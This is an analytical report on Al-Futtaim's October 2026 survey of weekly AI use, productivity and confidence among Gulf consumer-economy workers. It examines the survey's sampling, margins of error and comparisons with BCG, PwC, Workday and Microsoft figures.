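# The Al-Futtaim study of AI use among Gulf workers (October 2026)

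## The study, its publisher and its main findings

The Al-Futtaim study of AI use among Gulf workers is a survey report published in October 2026 by Al-Futtaim, a family-owned business group based in Dubai. The survey covered 1,143 employees in the six countries of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Most use AI every week and believe it makes them more productive. Far fewer feel confident using it, and even fewer have had much training.

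The fullest public account is Al Bayan's *الثقة والمهارات.. الوقود الحقيقي لثورة الذكاء الاصطناعي خليجياً* (2026), an article that the Dubai daily ran on 22 October. The headline translates roughly as "Confidence and skills: the real fuel of the Gulf's AI revolution". Al-Futtaim's own report has an Arabic title meaning something like "Artificial Intelligence and Changes in the Gulf Workplace". Its full text had not come to light by early December 2026, on the group's website or anywhere else, and neither had any coverage in English. An outside reader therefore depends on one newspaper article for the figures. The main ones are these:

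| What workers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Using AI at least once a week | 82% |
| Using AI every day | one in three |
| Better productivity thanks to AI | 73% |
| High confidence in using AI | 39% |
| Extensive training in AI | 20% |

All five figures are self-reported. The 39% is the share who feel highly confident, not the share who would do well on a test. The meaning of the 20% depends on an Arabic adjective in Al Bayan that could as easily mean "intensive" as "extensive". The article gives no number of hours or days that would qualify, so one worker may have had a week's course in mind and another an afternoon with a software vendor.

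It is also unclear from the article whether the 73% is a share of everyone who answered or only of those who use AI. If it is a share of everyone, and all those reporting a gain are weekly users, then nearly nine in ten weekly users believe AI has made them more productive. If it is a share of weekly users only, then about 60% of the whole sample reported a gain.

Al Bayan adds comparisons between groups, such as workers with and without extensive training, and a ranking of obstacles, with data security at the top. It also reports that 53% of organisations encourage their staff to use AI. The survey questioned employees, not employers, so the figure is presumably the share of workers who say their employer encourages them. A large company with many respondents would then be counted many times.

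### Who answered, and how

The respondents worked in the "consumer economy", the study's term for technology, cars, health care, retail, hospitality, electronics and consumer goods. IBM, Microsoft and Inception42, which is part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, contributed to the report. Al Bayan does not specify whether they contributed money, data, analysis or only comment.

All three contributors sell AI systems or advice on how to use them. Companies that sell AI tools benefit from a finding that workers have taken up AI, and companies that sell consulting benefit from a finding that workers lack training. These interests don't make either finding wrong, but they are a reason to look at the method. The article offers no independent check on the method, since the only people it quotes are Al-Futtaim's chief AI officer and one executive from each of the three contributing companies.

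The published account of the method gives only the sample size, the markets and the sectors. It omits the fieldwork dates, which matter because AI products change so quickly that answers from January 2026 and September 2026 would describe different tools. It also omits the wording of the questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home will answer yes to "Do you use AI at least once a week?" but may answer no to "Do you use AI in your job?" Workers in a shop or a clinic could also take "AI" to mean a chatbot, a translation app or the forecasting software behind a stock order, and some people use such software without knowing it.

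The published account does not show that the organisers selected the 1,143 people at random, and the recruitment method could have affected the results. If they used an online survey panel, they would have reached people already at ease with digital tools, which would push the weekly-use figure up. If they used company email, they would have reached office staff more readily than people on a shop floor. A sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but only if it was random.

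Al Bayan gives no breakdown by country and does not say whether the results were weighted, meaning adjusted to give more influence to the answers of groups the sample has too few of. Saudi Arabia has more than half of the GCC's population and Bahrain only a few per cent. An even split of the sample would put about 190 people in each country, and without weighting a shop assistant in Manama would count as much as one in Riyadh, who represents far more workers. About 229 of the 1,143 respondents (20 per cent) had extensive training, which is fewer than 40 per country on an even split.

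It is not publicly known whether the survey included Al-Futtaim's own employees. The group could easily have reached them, and it has businesses in several of the surveyed sectors, including cars, retail, health care and technology. If they were included, some of the results reflect the habits of one employer's staff more than those of workers across the region.

### Why "82% of GCC workers" is too broad

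Al Bayan reports the 82% figure for workers in the consumer economy. People repeating the number could easily leave out that restriction and apply it to all GCC workers, a much larger and quite different population.

Foreigners hold most of the jobs in all six countries. Citizens tend to work for the state, while private employers rely on workers from South Asia, Southeast Asia, other Arab countries and elsewhere. Many of these workers are in construction, warehousing, driving or domestic work. The survey's list of sectors includes none of these, nor does it include government offices, schools, banks, or the oil and gas industry. Some of the missing groups, such as bank staff, may well use AI more than the people in the sample, while construction labourers and domestic workers very probably use it less. The survey has no data on any of them, so the broad claim could overstate or understate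 AI use, though the large number of manual workers makes an overstatement more likely.

The share of foreign workers also matters within the surveyed sectors. A hotel in Doha or a car dealership in Dubai may employ people whose first languages are Hindi, Malayalam, Tagalog, Nepali and Arabic. A questionnaire only in English and Arabic would lean towards the better educated among them, and the published account does not specify which languages were used. A foreign worker's right to stay also usually depends on having a job. If an employer who was promoting AI distributed the questionnaire, some workers would have had a reason to give the answers the employer wanted.

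Technology stands out among the seven sectors. People who work in it have more occasion to use AI than people who stock shelves or clean hotel rooms, and their number in the sample is unknown. If, for illustration, a quarter of the respondents worked in technology and 95% of them used AI every week, the other six sectors would average about 78%. That is still high, but weekly AI use in the consumer economy in the ordinary sense of shops, hotels and showrooms would be below the headline figure.

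Dayanand reports in *GCC AI adoption hits 93% among frontline workers, BCG report finds* that another survey, by the Boston Consulting Group, put AI adoption at 93% among frontline workers, those without managerial duties.

### Al-Futtaim and its interest in AI

Al-Futtaim dates from the 1930s. It distributes Toyota cars in the UAE, runs IKEA and Marks & Spencer stores, and has businesses in property, financial services and health care. Majid Al Futtaim, the shopping-mall operator, is a separate company that another member of the family founded.

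Early in 2024 Al-Futtaim, which then had more than 33,000 employees, created the post of chief AI officer and gave it to Moza Omar Al Futtaim. The group said her task was to bring AI into all its divisions, including Blue, its customer rewards programme. In January 2025 it added an AI feature to the Blue app that recommends products, handles purchases across several brands in one step and books test drives.

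By the summer of 2026 the group had more than 40,000 employees in some 20 countries. That figure comes from an interview with David Henderson, the group's head of human resources, in Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد في التوظيف لكن القرار النهائي «بشري»* (2026), whose headline means "AI helps with hiring but the final decision is 'human'". Henderson said the number of employees in AI learning programmes had risen from 1,012 to 8,013, and hours of AI learning from 1,702 in 2024 to more than 43,000 in little more than the first half of 2026.

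If all the hours belong to the 8,013 participants, each has had a little over five on average, which few people would call extensive training. The participants make up about a fifth of the staff, and 20% of workers in the survey report extensive training, but nothing published connects the two figures. The first measures enrolment in a company's programmes, while the second relies on workers' own descriptions of their training.

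The group fills about 5,000 vacancies a year, through outside hiring and internal moves, and Henderson said it also uses AI in this process in four ways. Software sorts and ranks CVs, and scores recorded video interviews on the content of the answers and on signs such as communication skills. AI also drafts job advertisements in the house style, and an assistant on LinkedIn searches for candidates and writes to them. He said people make the final choice. Al-Futtaim's *How Enterprises Are Adopting AI at Scale* also lists agentic AI, which carries out parts of a workflow on its own, among the AI capabilities the group is building.

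The survey's publisher is a large employer with its own AI programme to run and justify. It has practical reasons to find out how shop, showroom and clinic staff get on with AI tools, and it also has reason to favour a result in which use is already high and the remedy is more of the training it has begun to provide.

### The 2025 retail white paper

Al-Futtaim had published on the subject before the survey. In March 2025 the group hosted a roundtable on AI in Gulf retail, and in April it turned the discussion into a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence in GCC Retail* (2025), which it released with Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence during Dubai AI Week.

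Skills were the main theme. Nearly 93% of the participants named a lack of skilled people as a major barrier to AI in retail, according to Communicate Online's *Al-Futtaim White Paper*. More than 70% named data preparation and management, and nearly half named a lack of executive support. One participant said, "No organisation can leverage AI if its workforce cannot leverage AI." The recommendations included targeted training, partnerships with universities and a specific executive programme run by the university that had helped to produce the paper.

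The 93% figure comes from an informal poll of a small group. Al-Futtaim does not give the number of people polled, but the percentages fit a group of about 15: 14 out of 15 is 93%, six out of 15 is the 40% who rated AI adoption in Gulf retail as low, and one out of 15 is the 7% who rated it very high. A group of 30 could produce the same percentages, so 15 is only an inference.

The white paper acknowledges thirteen participants by name. Three worked for Al-Futtaim and seven for companies that sell technology or consulting: Accenture, Alibaba Cloud, Amazon Web Services, IBM, SAP and Microsoft, which had two. The list includes no one from a rival store chain. One of the Microsoft participants, Rima Semaan, is also among the four executives Al Bayan quoted on the 2026 survey.

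The question printed above the chart of barriers also doesn't match the results. It is about the "single biggest" barrier, but the shares add up to more than 200%. Participants must have been able to choose several answers, so the 93% is the share who consider skills a serious barrier, though not necessarily the biggest.

The 2025 and 2026 figures do not show a change over time, because they come from different groups answering different questions. In the 2025 white paper, 93% of roundtable guests blamed a shortage of skills and 40% called adoption low. These guests were executives and specialists judging a whole industry, and "skilled talent" in the white paper meant data scientists and engineers as well as ordinary staff who can handle AI. In the 2026 survey, only 25% of workers named a lack of formal training as an obstacle, and 82% used AI every week. The respondents were employees in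 seven sectors, including retail, describing their own working week.

Staff can also use AI heavily at companies that have adopted little of it. The white paper's notes on the discussion include a remark by the group's guests that most employees already use AI. The remark gave no figure, but it matches the survey's first finding and came eighteen months before the survey appeared.

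## How many Gulf workers use AI each week

About 937 of the 1,143 respondents, or 82%, gave an answer that counted as weekly use. Al-Futtaim has not published its question, but questionnaires like this usually offer a list of frequencies, and analysts add up every answer from "once a week" upwards. If one in three respondents uses AI every day, that is about 380 people. Another 560 or so, nearly half the sample, use it every week but not every day. This group could include both someone who opens a chatbot four working days out of five and someone who used AI once last week to translate an email.

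Errors can arise before the answers are counted. Besides the recruitment method and the vagueness of the term "AI", many of the people invited never reply, and those who do tend to be interested in the subject. Respondents may also misremember how often they use AI. For example, someone who tried a chatbot twice last month may remember that as "about every week".

A survey can greatly overstate AI use, even when every respondent tells the truth, if users are more likely than non-users to reply. Suppose 70% of workers use AI every week and the organisers invite 1,000 workers, 700 users and 300 non-users. If 20% of the users and 10% of the non-users reply, the organisers hear from 140 users and 30 non-users and report weekly use of 82%, which is 12 points too high. Inviting 10,000 people would produce the same 82% if the reply rates stayed the same.

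Survey questions can fail to separate AI use at work from use elsewhere. *AI use and enthusiasm for tech in UAE higher than global average* (Combs, 2025) reports on a survey by the consultancy KPMG in which the vast majority of UAE respondents had used AI for "work, study or personal purposes". That wording covers a student doing homework as well as a nurse writing up notes, so the result doesn't measure how many people use AI in their jobs. If Al-Futtaim's question was equally broad, some of its 82% reflects use outside work.

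### The margin of error

Even a well-run survey of a random sample can miss the true share by chance, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. The standard formula for the likely size of the miss is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share the survey found, as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the result of a random sample and the true share. A range extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of p would include the true share in about 95 of every 100 random samples.

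For weekly use, p is 0.82, so p(1 − p) is 0.1476. Dividing that by 1,143 gives 0.000129, and the square root is 0.0114. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, so the range runs from 79.8% to 84.2%. The same steps give a larger margin of 2.8 points for the 39% who feel highly confident, because p(1 − p) grows as a share approaches 50%. The gap between 82% and 39% is too wide for chance alone to explain.

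Results for a single country would be much less precise. With about 190 respondents per country, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about seven points. Comparing two countries combines the uncertainty of both, so if weekly use were near 82% in Kuwait and Oman, a difference of less than about eight points between them could easily be due to chance.

The formula also assumes that the organisers picked each respondent independently. People who work together tend to have the same software and the same boss, so 57 answers from one company carry less information than 57 answers from 57 companies. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of respondents per employer and ρ measures how alike colleagues are. Nobody outside the project knows how many employers were involved, but if 20 employers supplied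 about 57 people each and ρ was only 0.05, the multiplier would be 3.8, and the margin on the 82% would rise from 2.2 points to 4.3.

These margins of error are valid only for a random sample. They don't include errors from coverage, recruitment or question wording, any of which could be several times larger.

### Four other surveys of AI use

Other surveys offer a rough check, since different organisers make different mistakes. Four recent surveys cover all or part of the Gulf, and all four show high AI use.

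The 93% figure for frontline workers that the Gulf press reported comes from *AI at Work* (2026), the fourth edition of the Boston Consulting Group's annual survey. It had 11,749 respondents in 14 markets, and its "Middle East" market consists of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar. The second survey, the *Middle East Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2025* (2025) from the professional services firm PwC, had 1,286 respondents from the public and private sectors.

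The other two cover only the UAE. On 25 October 2026, three days after its Al-Futtaim story, Al Bayan reported on a study by Workday, an American company that sells software for personnel and finance departments. The article's headline, *75 % من موظفي الإمارات يعززون قراراتهم بفضل الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), means "75% of UAE employees strengthen their decisions thanks to AI". The most recent figure comes from Abigael (2026), *AI used by 85 per cent of UAE workers*, published on 5 November in the Abu Dhabi daily The National.

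| Survey | Who answered | Sample | What counted as use | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Futtaim, in Al Bayan | Consumer-economy workers in six Gulf states | 1,143 | At least once a week | October 2026 | 82% |
| BCG | White-collar staff without managerial duties in four Gulf states | About 120 (estimate) | Daily or several times a week | June 2026 | 93% (74% globally) |
| PwC | Public and private employees in the Middle East | 1,286 | In their jobs, in the past 12 months | 2025 | 75% |
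| Workday, in Al Bayan | UAE employees, probably all of them AI users | Not reported | At least once a week | October 2026 | About 90% |
| Abigael | Workers in the UAE | Part or all of a study of more than 5,000 residents | Use at work | November 2026 | 85% |

PwC's loose question produced the lowest share of the five surveys, and BCG's strict one produced the highest. If all five had measured the same people at the same time, the order would have been reversed, because anyone who used AI several times this week also used it at least once this week and at least once in the past year. Most of the differences must therefore come from who answered, when, and how they understood the question.

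BCG's respondents differ most from the people in Al-Futtaim's sectors. BCG defines frontline employees as white-collar employees without managerial responsibilities, which excludes waiters and warehouse workers. Its chart of company size also starts at $100 million in annual revenue, so small firms are missing. Even among BCG's frontline employees, AI use varies widely by type of work. Worldwide, 88% of those in IT are regular users, compared with 68% in sales and business development and 61% in operations and production. Shops, hotels and car dealerships employ many people in sales and operations, so one would expect them to have a lower figure than BCG's.

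The Gulf part of BCG's sample is also small. The order of its chart of markets implies 355 respondents in the Middle East, and roughly a third of all its respondents are frontline employees. The 93% is therefore based on about 120 people, of whom only eight or nine were not regular users. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. People Matters' *GCC leads global workplace AI adoption* makes the finding sound broader than it is, because the survey left out Bahrain and Oman and the article changes "several times a week" to "weekly". It also gives the share for Gulf managers and leaders as 95%, so rank makes little difference there. Worldwide, BCG found 74% among frontline employees, 88% among managers and 93% among leaders.

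The 2025 edition of BCG's *AI at Work* surveyed more than 1,000 people in the Gulf and found that 87% used AI regularly, compared with 72% worldwide. That figure covers all ranks, while the 93% in the newer edition covers only frontline staff, so the difference doesn't show that use rose.

The surveys' dates matter because AI use is rising quickly. Regular use among BCG's frontline respondents worldwide rose from 51% in the 2025 edition to 74% in the 2026 edition, or nearly two percentage points a month. PwC's survey is the oldest in the table, which probably explains part of its low result. PwC also asked specifically about use in people's jobs, so private use shouldn't have counted.

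PwC's sample does not look representative of the workforce either. In the UAE edition of its *Middle East Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2025*, 48% of respondents held managerial roles, which can't be true of the whole workforce in a country with so many builders, drivers and cleaners. PwC's *Confidence, trust and talent upskilling* describes the people surveyed in the UAE as "a young, highly-educated segment". With fewer managers and graduates in the sample, the 75% would probably have been lower.

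Sources also differ on how far the region is ahead of the world. PwC's regional page puts the global figure at 69%, six points below the region's. *Middle East workers lead the world on AI adoption at work*, a Middle East AI News article on the same survey, puts it at 54%, 21 points below. The two global figures may cover different populations.

Workday's 90% may not measure adoption. For the global study of the same name, Hanover Research, a market research company, surveyed 3,200 full-time employees in November 2025 (Workday, 2026). All worked for organisations with revenue of at least $100 million, and all were already active users of AI. Workday's *Hong Kong organisations are leaving AI gains on the table* describes the sample in the same way, so the company's local editions seem to draw on the global study. If the UAE edition does too, its 90% is the share of AI users who use AI every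 week, the other 10% use it less often, and people who never use it were not surveyed.

Al Bayan reports that 58% of Workday's UAE respondents use AI several times a week and 18% use it every day. If the first group includes the second, 58% use it more than once a week; if not, 76% do. The figure in BCG's survey is 93%. In Al-Futtaim's study, one in three respondents use AI daily, almost double Workday's share, even though the study included people who rarely or never use it. If Workday's UAE answers also date from November 2025, their age could explain some of these differences. Even so, the surveys differ much more on how often people use AI than on whether they use it.

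The 85% figure in The National comes from the largest study but has the least detail so far. Abigael reports that the study involved more than 5,000 UAE residents and also covered health and investment advice. The 85% refers to workers, so it is based on fewer people than the full sample unless everyone in the study had a job. The Malayalam news site Sirajlive (2026), reporting on what appears to be the same study, specifies use in the workplace. The headline figure isn't tied to any frequency of use, so it might include people who used AI at work only once. If 5,000 workers had answered, the formula would give a margin of only one point, but a large sample doesn't correct for a poor method of recruitment.

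### The workers these surveys miss

Anil Khurana, a professor at Georgetown University's business school, estimates in the university's *AI and Opportunities for Local Talent in the Gulf* that AI will have a meaningful effect on 8 to 12 million jobs in the GCC by 2030. He expects hardly any direct effect on another 21 to 25 million, mostly in construction, logistics, domestic work and other manual occupations. On these numbers, roughly two in three jobs belong to people whom researchers surveying AI use at work would find hard to reach and might not think to include.

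The estimate is rough. Khurana puts the total workforce at 35 million in one place and 33 million in another, and subtracting the 8 to 12 million leaves 21 to 25 million only if the total is 33 million. His figures for citizens are also inconsistent. If citizens held 85% of the 12 million government jobs, about 10 million would be employed, but he says about 6 million are. The employment totals come from sources such as the World Bank, the International Labour Organization and national statistical offices. The division by exposure to AI relies largely on his interviews with executives and experts in the region.

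Khurana was also estimating how AI will affect jobs, not whether the people in them use it. A mason whose trade AI barely affects might still ask a chatbot every week to explain letters from his bank. He would count as a weekly user if a survey question covered any use of AI, but as a non-user if it covered only use for his job.

The share of Gulf workers who use AI each week depends heavily on manual and domestic workers, who hold roughly 23 million of the region's 33 million jobs. Assuming that 82% of the other 10 million workers use AI every week, the rate for the whole workforce would be roughly 25% if no manual or domestic workers do, 39% if a fifth of them do, and 60% if half of them do. None of the five surveys can narrow that range by much. BCG's frontline results exclude manual workers by definition, Workday's global study excluded everyone who didn't already use AI, and almost half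 of PwC's UAE respondents were managers.

Retail, hospitality and health care employ many people who work with their hands, so Al-Futtaim's sample could be better than the others in this respect if the organisers reached shelf stackers and hospital porters as well as office staff.

Khurana puts "individual adoption" in the Gulf at about 80% as of mid-2025. He doesn't define the population, but it is unlikely to be the entire workforce, because that would mean most builders and housemaids were already using AI. People in the region seem to cite a figure of about 80% for workers in general, although the surveys behind such figures mainly cover office workers.

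### Estimates from usage records

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code, during the period in question. The estimate is based on telemetry, the anonymous records that software sends back to its maker, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to answer.

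Microsoft's records don't cover everyone, so it estimates the total number of AI users in each country. According to the *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), it combines the share of users in the records who engage with AI, the estimated number of people in the country who have a desktop computer, and the country's ratio of mobile to desktop use. Microsoft then divides the estimated number of AI users by the working-age population. It also adjusts for differences in internet access and in the market shares of devices and operating systems. Microsoft acknowledges that "no single metric is perfect" but calls this one the strongest cross-country measure available.

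The UAE ranks first in the world by this measure. Its share rose from 64.0% in the second half of 2025 to 70.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and Al Bayan reported 73.3% for the second quarter. The worldwide share in that quarter was 18.8%, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026), a Thai report on the release. These usage records make Al-Futtaim's result for the UAE look plausible. If nearly three-quarters of all working-age residents used generative AI at some point in three months, weekly use by 82% of staff in technology, retail, health care and similar sectors would not be surprising.

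The Emirati estimate may itself be too high. Suppose that Khurana's proportions apply to the UAE, so that about 70% of working-age adults have manual or domestic jobs. Even if everyone else used AI, an overall rate of 73.3% would require about 62% of manual and domestic workers to have used it too. They may well have, since smartphones are common and chatbots now work well in many South Asian languages. But many of these workers have a phone and no computer, so the estimate for them depends heavily on the ratio Microsoft uses to estimate phone use from desktop use. An error in that ratio would matter more in the UAE than in a country where most people have both devices.

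The rest of the Gulf is far behind the UAE. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* gives Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025 as 38.3% in Qatar, 26.2% in Saudi Arabia and 24.2% in Oman. Qatar had reached 41.8% by the first quarter of 2026. RYT9 reports that Saudi Arabia rose from 30th place to 25th in the second quarter. Italy held 25th place a quarter earlier with 30.2%, so the Saudi share was probably a little above 30%. Because Saudi Arabia has a large population, a regional average would be much closer to its figure than to the UAE's.

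These lower figures are hard to reconcile with weekly use of 82% across six countries. If the Saudi share were that high, the rate of weekly use among consumer-economy workers would be more than two and a half times the rate of any use over three months among the country's working-age people. Part of the gap could come from definitions, because Microsoft's telemetry covers only generative AI and Al-Futtaim's respondents may have counted other software. Microsoft may also miss some use on phones, and people in paid work probably use AI more than those who are studying, retired early or at home. Microsoft contributed to the Al-Futtaim report, so its estimate is not fully independent, but it has no obvious reason to underestimate Saudi use.

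Another possibility is that much of Al-Futtaim's sample came from the UAE, where the group is based and respondents would have been easiest to reach. For example, if half the respondents lived there and 90% of them used AI every week, a rate of 74% in the other five countries would produce the headline figure. Separate results for each country, even with margins of error of several points, would show whether Saudi and Omani workers report using AI as often as workers in Dubai.

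## Why most workers do not feel highly confident using AI

About 446 of the 1,143 respondents, or 39%, say they feel highly confident using AI. Al-Futtaim has not published the question or the possible answers, so it is unclear what the rest said. Surveys usually measure confidence on a scale of four or five steps, and "highly confident" sounds like the top step or the top two. Many of the remaining 61% could have chosen an answer like "fairly confident", which would not mean they lack confidence.

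The result depends heavily on where analysts set the cutoff for confidence. Suppose that 15% of respondents had answered "extremely confident", 24% "very confident", 40% "fairly confident", 15% "slightly confident" and 6% "not at all confident". Analysts could truthfully report that 39% are highly confident or, for a much more positive headline, that 79% are at least fairly confident.

Language may have affected the answers too. The Arabic word Al Bayan used for confidence, *thiqa*, also means "trust". If the Arabic questionnaire used the same word, some people may have rated their trust in AI instead of their ability to use it.

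### How many weekly users lack high confidence

In the Al-Futtaim study, 82% of respondents use AI every week and 39% are highly confident using it. The 43-point difference equals the share who use AI weekly without high confidence only if every highly confident respondent is also a weekly user. The published figures don't show how far the two groups overlap, but if both questions went to the whole sample, that share is between 43% and 61%.

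The overlap can't be larger than 39%, because that is the share of all highly confident people. To find the smallest possible overlap, start with the 18% who don't use AI every week. Even if all of them feel highly confident, another 21% of the sample must be both highly confident and weekly users:

smallest overlap = 39% − (100% − 82%) = 21%

Subtracting each overlap from 82% gives the share of workers who use AI weekly without high confidence, and dividing that by 82% gives their share of weekly users.

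| | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with high confidence | 39% of sample | 21% of sample |
| Weekly users without high confidence | 43% of sample | 61% of sample |
| Share of weekly users without high confidence | 52% | 74% |

The lowest possible value is therefore 43%. The true value is probably closer to that than to 61%, since people who seldom use a tool seldom feel highly confident with it. If one in five of the less frequent users felt highly confident, they would make up 3.6% of the sample, and about 57% of weekly users would lack high confidence. If only weekly users were asked the confidence question, 61% of them would lack high confidence. In every case, more than half of weekly users don't feel highly confident using AI.

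Even so, subtracting the 39% from the 82% compares a fairly low bar for use with a high bar for confidence. Someone who uses AI once a week counts towards the 82%, but someone who is "fairly confident" may not count towards the 39%. About one in three respondents use AI every day, which is fewer than the share who feel highly confident, so the gap would disappear if only daily use counted.

### Other confidence figures

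BCG's surveys of AI use in four Gulf states also measured confidence, which fell from 51% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, when the worldwide figure was 36%. Each Gulf sample had at least 1,000 people. If the samples were random, the margin of error for the change would be about 4.4 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain a six-point fall.

In its 2024 survey, BCG asked respondents to rank seven sentiments about AI's effect on work, not to rate their own skills, so the fall in confidence doesn't show that Gulf workers became less sure of their skills. The confidence figure is the share who put confidence in their top two. BCG (2023) described the question as being about AI's effect on work when it announced the first edition, and BCG (2024) wrote of confidence "about the technologies' impact on their work". A sales manager who expects AI to help her company may rank confidence first without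 ever having written a prompt. A programmer who uses AI expertly but expects to lose his job to it may rank concern and anxiety highest.

Each worker's top two sentiments are also counted equally, so the shares for all the sentiments add up to 200%, and when one gains, the others must together lose the same amount. For 2025, BCG reported worldwide shares of 54% for curiosity, 52% for optimism, 36% for confidence, 28% for concern and 11% for anxiety, which leaves 19 points for the rest of the list. Dayanand reports in *GCC emerges as global AI leader with highest frontline adoption after US* that Gulf optimism rose nine points to 58% in the 2025 survey. Some workers may have moved optimism into their top two and confidence down to third place without feeling any less confident.

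Differences between countries also suggest that the question measures mood. In 2024 the confidence figure was 54% in India and 34% in the United States, where many people know how to use AI. BCG thought the positive views in markets including Brazil, India and the Middle East probably reflected young, optimistic populations and strengthening economies.

A newer BCG measure is closer to Al-Futtaim's. *Strategy Matters More Than Tools*, the slides for BCG's 2026 survey, reports that 55% of respondents "feel confident working with AI" at companies that have only introduced AI tools, compared with 66% at companies that are also redesigning work or building new products around AI. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 63% worldwide. The ranking question gave 36% a year earlier, and the change of question probably explains much of the difference. BCG gives no separate Gulf figure for the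 new measure, and feeling "confident" is a weaker claim than feeling highly confident.

"Confidence" has another meaning in Ghaith (2026), *Experienced professionals are UAE's most confident AI users at work*, which reports on a UAE survey by the consultancy SixthFactor. In the survey, 65.7% of residents said they believe AI tools improve their daily productivity. The share was highest, at 70.9%, among people aged 35 to 44, and the article calls experienced professionals the most confident users on that basis. But someone can find AI useful and still be unsure how to use it well, so the 65.7% is closer in meaning to the 73% of Al-Futtaim's respondents who reported better productivity than to the 39% confidence figure.

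The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the survey result closest in wording to Al-Futtaim's. Technical Review Middle East's *Closing the AI confidence gap at work* reports that Pew found 22% of men and 15% of women "very confident" using AI tools. About half of each group use chatbots. If Pew put the question to everyone and only chatbot users said they were very confident, the shares among users would be about 44% for men and 32% for women. At most 48% of Al-Futtaim's weekly users are highly confident. The populations differ, but the comparison gives no reason to think that Gulf workers are unusually unconfident.

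### Low confidence as a lack of skill

Moza Omar Al Futtaim told Al Bayan that employees need both skills and confidence to use AI effectively. If that is right, many workers are getting less out of AI than they could because they don't know how to use it well.

Practice may build confidence. In BCG's 2024 survey, 20% of non-users reported confidence, compared with 32% of those who used generative AI at least monthly and 49% of those who used it at least weekly. The Al-Futtaim study similarly found that workers with extensive training are more confident. However, confident people may also be quicker to take up the tools, and BCG measured confidence as a sentiment.

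Workers' own descriptions of what goes wrong provide more direct evidence. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, the same threshold as in the Al-Futtaim figure. Of these, 72 described struggling to get better answers from the AI, and 58 described struggling to judge its answers, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject. One woman's colleagues gave her negative feedback on a document that ChatGPT had helped her write, but she didn't know how she could have improved it.

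Low confidence doesn't always make people careful. Some participants doubted their own ability to check grammar or write a legal letter, so they accepted the AI's version by default. Workers like these might be among the 61% in Al-Futtaim's survey, and more skill would help both them and their employers.

### Low confidence as reasonable caution

AI tools make mistakes and don't reliably signal when they do. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the confidence that language models assigned to their own answers on multiple-choice questions with the confidence they assigned to answers from a user. The models' confidence was largely unrelated to whether an answer was right. In one cluster of wrong answers, they assigned almost no confidence to an answer from the user but up to 60% when the answer was their own. A worker who has noticed that a chatbot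 can sound sure and be wrong has a good reason not to feel highly confident using AI.

In BCG's 2026 survey, 52% of respondents worldwide agreed that AI had increased the time they spend reviewing and correcting its output, while 25% disagreed. A worker who regularly finds errors in that output may use AI well and still hesitate to choose the top answer on a confidence scale.

The survey by Lee and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations because it measured three kinds of confidence. Participants described 936 real tasks for which they had used AI. For each task, they rated from one to five their confidence in their own ability to do it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the output. They also reported whether they had thought critically about the task, for example by refining a prompt or checking facts against another source, and said they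 had done so for 59% of the tasks.

The researchers then estimated how each kind of confidence was related to critical thinking, holding the other factors constant. The coefficients were 0.26 for confidence in oneself, −0.69 for confidence in the AI and 0.31 for confidence in evaluating its output. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the number that multiplies the odds for each extra point of confidence. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was therefore associated with about half the odds of critical thinking (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50).

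For a task with a 60% chance of critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI is associated with a lower chance, about 43%. One more point of self-confidence is associated with a chance of about 66%, and one more point of confidence in evaluating the output with about 67%. The two increases are less certain than the decrease because their p-values, 0.026 and 0.046, are not far below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

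Workers who say they feel confident "using AI" could mean any of these three kinds of confidence. An employer should want the 39% figure to rise if it reflects workers' confidence that they can spot a bad answer. But if they are confident that the AI will get things right, a higher figure could mean that fewer people check its work. Al-Futtaim's published results don't distinguish between the two.

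Lee and colleagues did not independently measure how well participants thought or worked. Participants judged their own critical thinking, and some confused needing less effort overall with needing less critical thinking. About 72% were under 35, and all were fluent in English. The researchers also note that their analysis doesn't establish cause. People may check less because they trust the AI, or they may have learned to trust it on easy tasks that needed little checking. Six of the seven researchers work at Microsoft Research, but the result does little to promote AI.

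### Whether people know how well they do with AI

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and actual performance. Someone who is 80% sure of each of 100 answers is well calibrated if 80 of them are right and overconfident if only 60 are. A survey that asks about confidence without testing performance can't measure calibration, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem before choosing an answer. They got 12.98 right on average, compared with 9.45 for 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems without AI in an earlier study. But they thought they had got 16.50 right, an overestimate of about three and a half points.

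Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings. Most also did little to question the AI, and 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily, often copying in the problem and taking the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

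The second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues doesn't support the conclusion that AI makes people overconfident. They promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment and this time recruited their own comparison group.

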